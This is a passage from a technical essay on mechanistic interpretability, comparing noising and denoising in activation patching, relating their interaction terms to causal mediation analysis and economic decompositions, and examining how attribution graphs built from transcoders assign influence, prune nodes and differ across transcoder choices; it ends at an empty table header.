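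Automated methods still require choosing which run to patch. In EAP, a gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of patching a corrupted value into that run, whereas a gradient from the corrupted run estimates the effect of patching in a clean value.

### Two directions of the same division

Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising, and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out how the two are related. Consider one head and its bypass, the information that reaches later layers by a route around it. Each can be clean or corrupted, so there are four possible runs. If Y(head, bypass) is the logit difference, then

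denoising effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

pure direct effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The pure direct effect is what the bypass achieves while the head stays corrupted. The interaction term is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, and substituting the definitions gives

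noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

total effect = denoising effect + pure direct effect + interaction

For L9H9, the denoising effect is 2.575 and the interaction is −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294.

These equations are the economists' two-factor identity, with the head and its bypass as the two factors and the corrupted prompt as the starting point. If the head becomes clean first, it contributes its denoising effect, and the bypass contributes the pure direct effect plus the interaction. If the bypass becomes clean first, it contributes only the pure direct effect, and the head contributes its noising effect. These are the two polar decompositions, and two factors allow no other orders. Both decompositions are exact, so 2.575 and 0.294 are correct contributions for L9H9. Averaging them, as the economists do, would give 1.43.

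The interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the denoising effect of the protein and the pure direct effect of the drug are both zero, even though patients recover. If the two are added one at a time, the whole effect is attributed to whichever is added last.

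The term "natural indirect effect" is confusing here because it can mean either the denoising effect or the noising effect. It comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of effects that pass through an intermediate variable, or mediator. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it as the effect of changing only the mediator while everything else keeps its starting value. If the corrupted prompt is the start, this is the denoising effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele includes the interaction, which makes it the noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the term in his sense, as does *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, which combines the effect that widened venules would have on anyone with the extra effect that they have only in smokers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use the term for a noising effect, but they apply Pearl's definition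 with the clean prompt as the start. Readers therefore need to check which run received the patch.

### When the two directions agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for its bypass. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the mixtures of clean and corrupted values that lie between the four runs. Then

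interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in that region)

Curvature here measures how much the model's response to one change depends on other changes. The interaction is zero if the head's output is the same on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively. Because the bound contains the product of two distances, halving both cuts it to a quarter if the curvature stays the same. The results from the two directions can therefore differ only slightly when the prompts produce similar activations.

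The measured disagreement between noising and denoising varies greatly by task. On subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation between their effects is 0.996, where 1 means identical rankings of the components. On indirect object identification with the ABC corruption, it is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, where knowing one ranking is almost no help in predicting the other.

This pattern fits the formula, because corrupting an agreement prompt only requires changing its subject from singular to plural, whereas the ABC corruption changes every name and removes the repetition. But tasks differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one task is better evidence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment with symmetric token replacement, a milder corruption that swaps key words for similar ones. The interactions shrank sharply, and the two rankings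 nearly matched.

Under the ABC corruption, the induction head L5H5 has the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads. Under symmetric token replacement, which is milder, it and the other three induction heads drop out of the top 26. The two directions agree under the milder corruption partly because the experiment no longer detects heads on which they disagreed.

### What each direction misses

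Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with two logic gates. In an AND gate, the output needs both component A and component B to be clean. Noising either one destroys the output, so noising reveals both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the output, because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, one clean component is enough, so denoising reveals both components and noising reveals neither. In the identity, the interaction is positive for the AND gate and negative for the OR gate.

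Heads in GPT-2 small show both patterns. The table gives average effects over 1,000 pairs of prompts from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
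| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L8H6 is the most important head by noising but ranks 133rd by denoising. L9H6 drops from second to third from last, and its effect changes sign, so the claim that it helps GPT-2 small choose the right name is true in only one direction. L10H7 works against the right name in both directions.

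Denoising misses nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. The published circuit has 26 heads. The top 26 under noising include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but the top 26 under denoising include only one of them, L5H5. Denoising restores a clean signal about which name is repeated, but this doesn't help the name movers because the corrupted prompt contains Alice, Bob and Charlie, with no "Mary" or "John" to copy.

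L9H9 has a large denoising effect because its clean output already contains the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a clean activation from a late layer carries the results of all the clean computation before it. Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, so denoising does not show that the head was necessary.

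Noising can underestimate a component's effect when backup components compensate for it, as some heads did when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may have developed this robustness because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues, who call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, found in 2023 that later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring because the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice. But the remainder can be much smaller. The noising effect of L9H9 is only 11% of its denoising effect, and L9H6 has no noising effect.

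Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Wang and colleagues selected the eight because their direct effect exceeded 2% of the logit difference after the name movers were removed, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the backup heads matter more when the name movers are absent, as real substitutes should. For three of the four that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the noising effect changed by less than 0.02. L10H2, which copies both names equally, was a better substitute, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

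The largest change was in L10H7, a negative name mover, whose noising effect went from −1.25 to +0.27 once the name movers were removed. L11H2, a backup head that normally favours the wrong name, went from −0.36 to +0.24. So much of the compensation seems to come from heads that stop opposing the right answer, rather than from spare heads that start to produce it. A single interaction term can't reveal this pattern because it combines a head's relationships with all the others. Finding the pattern required removing groups of heads together.

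### Several mediators and the recanting witness

So far, each calculation has treated all the paths around a single head as one bypass. But a circuit claim usually follows effects through several components, some of which feed others. Epidemiologists have studied the same structure in people. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) examines the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure through two mediators, body mass index and the liver enzyme GGT. Body mass index may also affect GGT.

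Suppose a researcher wants the whole effect that passes through the enzyme, and nothing else. Body mass lies on both a path that should be active, from drinking to body mass to the enzyme to blood pressure, and a path that should be inactive, from drinking to body mass and straight to blood pressure. The calculation therefore needs each person's body mass to be what it would be with heavy drinking and, at the same time, what it would be without. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl described this problem in 2005. The variable is called a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take one value for one path and a different value for the other. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* states that, for human data, the natural direct and indirect effects then become unidentified. No amount of data will determine them without further assumptions.

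An experimenter can still carry out the calculation in a neural network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use separate copies so that a component can send its clean value along one path and its corrupted value along another. This makes the effect measurable, but later layers then receive a combination of values that no single prompt would produce. Measuring the effect also doesn't determine how to divide the total effect.

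With two mediators, there are four paths from drinking to blood pressure: through body mass alone, through the enzyme alone, through both, and through neither. The effect of each path depends on whether each of the other three is switched on, so it has 2³ = 8 versions. Daniel and colleagues show that exactly 24 of the ways to pick one version for each path add up to the total effect. There is one for each of the 4! orders in which the four paths can be switched on, just as four causes gave 24 decompositions of Dutch labour costs. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 8! = 40,320 decompositions.

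The two-layer network from the previous equation has the same four paths, but it is simpler than the medical case because x₀ and x₁ enter the output as separate terms, so they contribute the same amount in every order. Only x₂ and x₃ interact, inside f₁, so the 24 orders give only two answers. If the network also applied layer normalisation to the sum, as GPT-2 small does before computing logits, all four could interact.

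Some epidemiologists have measured each path with all the others switched off, which is a form of denoising. Daniel and colleagues point out that such effects don't generally add up to the total, so percentages computed from them are not shares of it. To make the problem manageable, they suggest concentrating on the effects that matter most for the question, merging some of the paths, or reporting an average over the 24 decompositions together with its spread. They know of no intuitive interpretation for the average when there are two or more mediators. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, instead keep the interactions as separate terms, which avoids assigning them to any path.

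### Choosing a direction and a baseline

Noising is easiest to justify when the question is about the intact model. The rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, so the result shows what the model would lose if the component stopped carrying the relevant information. Noising also reveals long chains in which every link is necessary, but it can miss a component when others carry the same information.

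Denoising is useful for finding which activations carry enough information to produce the answer. It can reveal redundant components because it restores one while the others stay corrupted. But a small effect may only mean that another part of the mechanism was missing, and a large effect may reflect computation done by earlier components.

Measuring both directions needs only one more patched run for each component, and the difference between them is informative. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that medical researchers should stop treating the interaction as a nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this argument to circuits. A large negative interaction suggests redundancy or compensation, while a large positive one suggests that the component depends on others. However, the negative name movers also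 have positive interactions, so the sign alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

The baseline needs just as much care. Setting a head's output to zero requires no second prompt, but later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used averages over three-name prompts, taken separately for each sentence template. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces such an average, so there is no matching corrupted run and no denoising effect to compare. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations that could occur.

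Another option is to add random noise to the prompt's embeddings, but the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared this with using a real alternative prompt. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head L5H6 with noise lowered this to 82.5%, while using a sentence with a different number instead left it almost unchanged at 88.0%. They speculate that the head helps to recognise that the preceding token is a number, which noise destroys and another number preserves. If so, both results are right, but only the noise experiment detects that function.

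A corrupted prompt from real text gives the most control if the experimenter knows what it changes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what each component tracks, and broad changes for checking that a proposed circuit is complete. They observe that small changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, so the two methods become more similar.

Well-chosen prompts can also separate causes that hardly interact. The S-inhibition heads pass two signals to the name movers, the name to avoid and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues built prompts that reversed either signal or both, and patched the resulting activations into the clean run. Reversing the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, reversing the name signal moved it to 1.77, and reversing both moved it to −3.16. Position therefore accounts for 68% of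 the total change if it is reversed first and 73% if it is reversed second, so it matters more than the name in either order.

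## Building an attribution graph: what is held fixed and what the graph then adds up

An attribution graph describes a single run of a model, whereas path patching compares runs on two prompts. The graph shows how much each word of the prompt and each internal feature contributed to later features and to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make these contributions add up by replacing some of the nonlinear parts of the model and freezing the rest. They developed the method at Anthropic, on an 18-layer research model and the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

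### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are the hardest part of the model to trace circuits through, because they are nonlinear and a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a module trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs.

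Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder with the residual stream gives the feature's pre-activation. The JumpReLU function sets the feature's activation to the pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold, and to zero otherwise. The feature then adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the output.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

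reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ (decoders from layer k to layer ℓ) × (activations at layer k), summed over k ≤ ℓ

Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstructed and real outputs, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

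Errors of this size build up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the research model at once, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because the researchers excluded every token that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

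The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and layer normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed. They also record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output at every layer and token position, and add it back as a constant. The corrected model, called the local replacement model, exactly matches the original's activations and logits on that prompt.

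The added constants appear in the graph as error nodes. They feed later nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The exact match is weak evidence that the transcoder captures the right mechanism, because adding back the error would make even an untrained transcoder match.

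### What an edge measures

The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (linear weight from s to t)

The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others go through attention heads, whose patterns are fixed. For a cross-layer feature, the weight adds up what s writes at each layer before t:

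weight = Σ (decoder of s for layer ℓ)ᵀ · J · (encoder of t)

where J is the matrix that carries a change in the stream from layer ℓ to t in the frozen model.

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation. The residual stream is now a sum of token embeddings, feature outputs, errors and attention head outputs, and each head, with its pattern fixed, is linear in the earlier stream, which is itself such a sum. Substituting backwards through the layers turns the stream at t into a weighted sum of tokens, features and errors alone, and taking the dot product with t's encoder keeps it a sum. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use the same equation with per-layer transcoders:

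pre-activation of t = Σ (edges into t)

Because this is a plain sum, each source contributes the same amount whatever order the sources are added in. The edge from s to t is also the amount that t's input would lose if s were set to zero and all other nodes kept their values. The baseline is therefore zero, which suits these features better than it suits attention heads, because nearly all the features are at zero on any given token.

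### What freezing decides in advance

The order problem remains, because freezing sets part of the order before the calculation starts. An attention head multiplies its attention pattern by its values, so if both start from zero, the whole product is an interaction term. Freezing the pattern assigns all of that term to the values and none of it to whatever made the head attend where it did.

Freezing attention sometimes leaves the interesting part of the computation out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. In the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the answer "B" traces back to features on the option labelled B, but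 the graph doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, still freezes attention, and its developers list this as the first thing to fix.

The sum also doesn't account for the effect of the threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and receives 0.4 from each of two sources, so its pre-activation is 0.8. Removing either source leaves 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation falls from 0.8 to 0. The two edges correctly divide the pre-activation, but they don't predict the effect of removing a source.

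*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this kind of switching happens. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating an MLP. The ones Li studied keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. In five public pairs of these autoencoders for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change. A graph that kept the original selection had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Reselecting the active features after the predicted change cut this to 0.121.

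Better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the output. When Li inserted both sets of predictions into the model on a subject-verb agreement task, the mean error in the logit difference was 0.285 with the new selection and 0.146 with the old one. The reconstruction error also changes when a feature is removed, and this cancels much of the jump from features switching on and off. Li got these figures with a strict limit on the number of active features. In a pair of autoencoders that kept every positive score, switching accounted for only 5% of the change. JumpReLU features also jump when they cross their threshold, as the features in Li's main test do, but Li did not measure them.

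### Indirect influence and the Leontief inverse

Edges give direct contributions, and a feature can also act on the output through others. Economists solved the corresponding problem for industries. A brewery buys aluminium cans, the can maker buys aluminium, and the smelter buys electricity. If the matrix A lists what each industry needs directly from every other per unit of output, A² lists what it needs through one intermediary, A³ through two, and so on. The Leontief inverse, which the Dutch decompositions used to account for indirect purchases, adds them all up:

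(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The identity matrix I stands for the unit of final product itself.

One entry of this matrix can combine a huge number of supply chains. Structural path analysis separates these chains and ranks them by size. Kammerath (2026), in *Visual Network Decomposition of the Leontief Inverse*, names a 1984 paper by Defourny and Thorbecke as the usual citation for the technique and applies a version of it to the electricity used in making American beer. In a table of 402 commodities, the nine largest chains covered 70% of the electricity, and covering the rest would take a very large number of small chains. Chains through cans, bottles and cardboard came to 106 million dollars, 23% of the total.

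Ameisen and colleagues use the same series to decide which nodes matter. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. With A as the resulting matrix, they compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

B is therefore the graph's Leontief inverse minus the identity matrix. A node's influence is the average of its entries in the rows for the likely output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. The main difference from the economic case is that the series stops at the longest path, because edges in an attribution graph only run forward, whereas industries buy from one another in loops and their series never ends.

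### Four nodes and three paths

A small example shows what the influence numbers mean. Token t supplies all the input of feature f. Feature g receives 0.4 of its input from t and 0.6 from f. The output y receives 0.3 from f and 0.7 from g. Multiplying along each path from t to y gives its strength:

| Path | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| t → f → y | 1 × 0.3 | 0.30 |
| t → f → g → y | 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 |
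| t → g → y | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |

The strengths of the three paths add up to 1, so they decompose the output. A feature's influence is the sum of the strengths of the paths through it, which is 0.30 + 0.42 = 0.72 for f and 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70 for g. These influences add up to 1.42 because the middle path passes through both features and counts twice, so they don't decompose the output.

When features are removed, the order matters again, even if no thresholds interfere. Switching off f lowers the output by 0.72, and then switching off g lowers it by a further 0.28. If g is switched off first, it accounts for 0.70 and f for only 0.30. The total drop is 1 in either order. Every edge in this graph is exact and linear, but each feature's share still depends on the order because part of what g passes on came from f.

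Trade statistics also count the same value more than once. If one country exports $60 of steel and another turns it into a car and exports it for $100, gross exports are $160, although the two countries created only $100 of value. Koopman, Wang and Wei published a method in 2014 for separating value added from value counted more than once, and Borin and Mancini later proposed different definitions. Kammerath notes that the row and column totals of the Leontief inverse double-count in the same way. Multiplying each entry by the share of value that the industry itself adds, and by the final demand for the product, corrects this. The contributions to a product then add up exactly to its final demand.

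In an attribution graph, influence starts only at tokens and error nodes, and features pass on what they receive. The influences of tokens and errors therefore add up to 1 without double counting, and the tokens' share is called the replacement score. If half of t's edge to g came from an error node instead, the path from the error to the output would have a strength of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the replacement score would be 0.86. For features, it is correct to say "72% of the influence passes through f", but "f contributes 72%" may lead readers to add that figure to the one for g.

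### Pruning

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest-ranked ones that together make up 80% of the summed influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it feeds, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the summed scores. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call both thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable.

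The 80% threshold is a share of total influence, which counts each path once per step. In the four-node example, t, f and g have influences of 1, 0.72 and 0.70, for a total of 2.42, which is also the average number of steps in a path. The first two nodes make up 71% of the total, and adding g would exceed 80%, so the rule drops g. Only the path t → f → y remains, with 30% of the strength. Real graphs have so many nodes that dropping one rarely removes as much, but the threshold still doesn't measure how much of the explanation remains.

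A better measure is the completeness score, which looks at the inputs of all the nodes, weighted by the nodes' influence, and gives the fraction that comes from tokens and features instead of errors. When researchers apply it to a pruned graph, they count the pruned nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
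|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

How a method treats negative edges also matters. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting them to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. Suppose f opposed the output in the four-node example, with a direct edge of −0.3.

| Treatment of the negative edge | Influence of f | Influence of g |
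|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Set to zero, inputs rescaled | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sign kept | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The top feature is f in the first row and g in the other two. With signs kept, f's positive effect on y through g nearly cancels its direct negative effect. Absolute values measure how much passes through a feature, while signed values measure its net effect. A feature with strong positive and negative effects will therefore look important when ranked by absolute values and negligible when ranked by signed values.

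Yang and colleagues prune by a different rule, deleting every edge whose absolute weight is below a cut-off, whether or not the node it feeds affects the output. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, kept the usual rule but varied the thresholds, pruning each graph for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B under nine settings. On average, only about a third of the edges kept by at least one of two settings were kept by both. He chose the settings to differ, pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse, so small adjustments to the defaults would probably change less.

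The edges that survived every setting were few but important. When Parekh copied the activations of their nodes from a prompt with one answer into a prompt with another, the logits shifted towards the first answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Copying every node that any setting had kept shifted them by 34.2, so a large part of the effect depended on nodes outside the shared set.

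Every version of the graph leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are at zero, so they do not appear in the graph, although their inactivity is part of why Haiku answers. The researchers found these refusal features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

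### Grouping features and testing the result

A pruned graph still has dozens of features with similar roles, which Ameisen and colleagues group by hand into supernodes. In one example, they gave the research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered on this prompt, so they grouped the three features into one supernode. The finished diagram has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its initial, and from those features to "DAG".

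Grouping changes the influence numbers. If f and g in the four-node example became one supernode, every path would pass through it once, and its influence would be 1 instead of 1.42. The researchers tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they wanted.

The diagram is then tested on the original model. The usual test multiplies a supernode's activations by −1 and checks whether the features downstream change as the graph predicts. On "36+59=", Haiku answers 95, and the graph has one set of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, which supports the idea that the two routes are separate. The 8 is what 9 + 9 would give, but suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest,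 so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digit.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers hold attention patterns fixed during the interventions too, so the tests cannot reveal effects that work through attention. They also fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and usually pick the range that gives the largest effect. As they point out, the tests are almost certain to confirm a direct edge from one feature to another under these conditions. The tests are informative about whether the change then spreads to a third feature and to the output.

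In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence in B. The rank correlation was 0.72, so influence is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. In a second check, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch was much worse over several layers, especially in the size of the changes, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

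### Other transcoders, other graphs

A graph's nodes depend on the transcoder. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a widely used open-source tool, lists three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, one per-layer and two cross-layer. The cross-layer sets have 426,000 and 2.5 million features. The tool's default thresholds are the same 0.8 and 0.98, so a user who changes only the transcoders can get three different graphs for one prompt.

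Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer graphs on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the research model completes with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merged these into features in the first layer. Paths averaged 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph, so the per-layer graph double-counts more.

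Cross-layer graphs also depend less on error nodes. On a prompt from a patent notice, the two types of graph had almost the same completeness, 0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The replacement score counts only paths to the output that start at a token, not at an error node, and the longer chains in per-layer graphs have more places where errors can enter.

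Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model may not compute that way. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this in a toy model of true-or-false logic where the correct circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. A LessWrong post of the same title adds that common sparsity penalties encourage this, and reports preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models. The penalties have this effect because a feature that writes directly to a later layer avoids the penalty for an intermediate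 feature.

Accuracy doesn't show which type to believe, because both types could match the original model while dividing the work differently. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs in a vision transformer.

The rule that limits active features also affects the graph, even between cross-layer transcoders of the same size. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. One had exactly 10 active features per token in every layer. Another had the same total of 360 but could distribute them freely across layers, and it used about 14 in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. The unexplained variance was almost the same, at 27.6% and 27.1%. The free version gave more complete graphs, but a reader might conclude from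 the fixed version that the last layer contributed a lot, and from the free version that it contributed almost nothing.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error nodes but make features more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A mechanism that appears as one node in a small dictionary may be spread over many nodes in a large one, each with a smaller influence and a greater chance of being pruned.

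Even the random seed used to train the sparse autoencoders changes the graph. Li trained autoencoders on the same layers from six seeds and tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's, writing each feature as a combination of the other seed's features. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights. When Li kept only the features that were active in the second seed, as an attribution graph does, the figure fell to 47%. Most of the loss came from features that narrowly missed the cut-off, so the autoencoders from the two seeds had learned more in common than their graphs showed.

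In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the model's own neurons. Many features were close copies of a single neuron, and these copies recurred more reliably when training started from another seed. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a strong match with another seed, and 7,600 of these were neuron copies. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. The other features also stayed closer to their random starting values and agreed less well with the MLP's response to small changes.

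The neuron copies also made up much of the graphs. In the last third of the layers, they were at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder but one. In early layers they were never more than a third of the nodes, so the late part of a graph is more likely than the early part to look the same with a different transcoder.

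## Finding out why the two methods disagree

An attribution graph and a patching experiment can give the same component very different scores on the same prompt. To find out why, a researcher can change one method, one choice at a time, until its score matches the other's. A single attention head is enough to illustrate this.

### Four answers for one attention head

Suppose a head puts attention weight q on one token, whose value is v, and the other tokens have a value of zero. The head's output is then q × v. On the clean prompt q is 0.8 and v is 5, so the output is 4.0. On the corrupted prompt q is 0.2 and v is 1, so the output is 0.2. The output falls by 3.8, and the usual methods credit the two factors as follows:

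| Method | Credit to v | Credit to q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Denoising | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of both orders | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Attribution graph, attention frozen | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Only the average of the noising and denoising effects adds up to the fall of 3.8, because the noising effects count the interaction term twice and the denoising effects leave it out. The graph's contributions add up to 4.0 because they divide the clean output itself, not the difference in output between the two prompts.

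To compare the graph with patching, it helps to restate its figure as an intervention. If v is zero and q stays at 0.8, the output falls from 4.0 to 0, so v's contribution is 4.0. Two changes turn this into the denoising effect:

1. Set v to its corrupted value of 1 instead of zero. The effect drops from 4.0 to 0.8 × (5 − 1) = 3.2, which is the noising effect.
2. Hold q at its corrupted value of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The effect drops from 3.2 to 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8, which is the denoising effect.

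The gap of 2.4 in the second step is the interaction term, the product of the two changes (0.6 × 4). It accounts for the whole disagreement, and all the figures were correct.

However, the size of each step depends on the order of the changes. If the researcher changes q first, the effect drops from 4.0 to 1.0, and changing the baseline then takes it to 0.8. The baseline accounts for 0.2 of the gap in this order and 0.8 when it is changed first. The procedure can show that these two choices explain the whole disagreement, but it can't give each choice a unique share.

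Subtracting one prompt's graph from the other's still credits the entire change to v. The graph for the corrupted prompt gives v a contribution of 0.2, so the difference is 3.8. Much of that change happened because the head attended less to the token, but neither graph has an edge that could show this.

### Seven sources of disagreement

In a real model, the researcher should first make sure that both methods use the same prompt and the same output, such as the logit difference between Mary and John. They should then write down what each method replaces, what it replaces it with, and what it holds fixed. After that, they can change these settings one at a time.

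Some disagreements would remain even if both methods were computed exactly, because the methods measure different things. These need to be labeled clearly but not corrected. Others exist only because one method approximates a quantity that an experiment could measure, and these need to be corrected.

| Source | Test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
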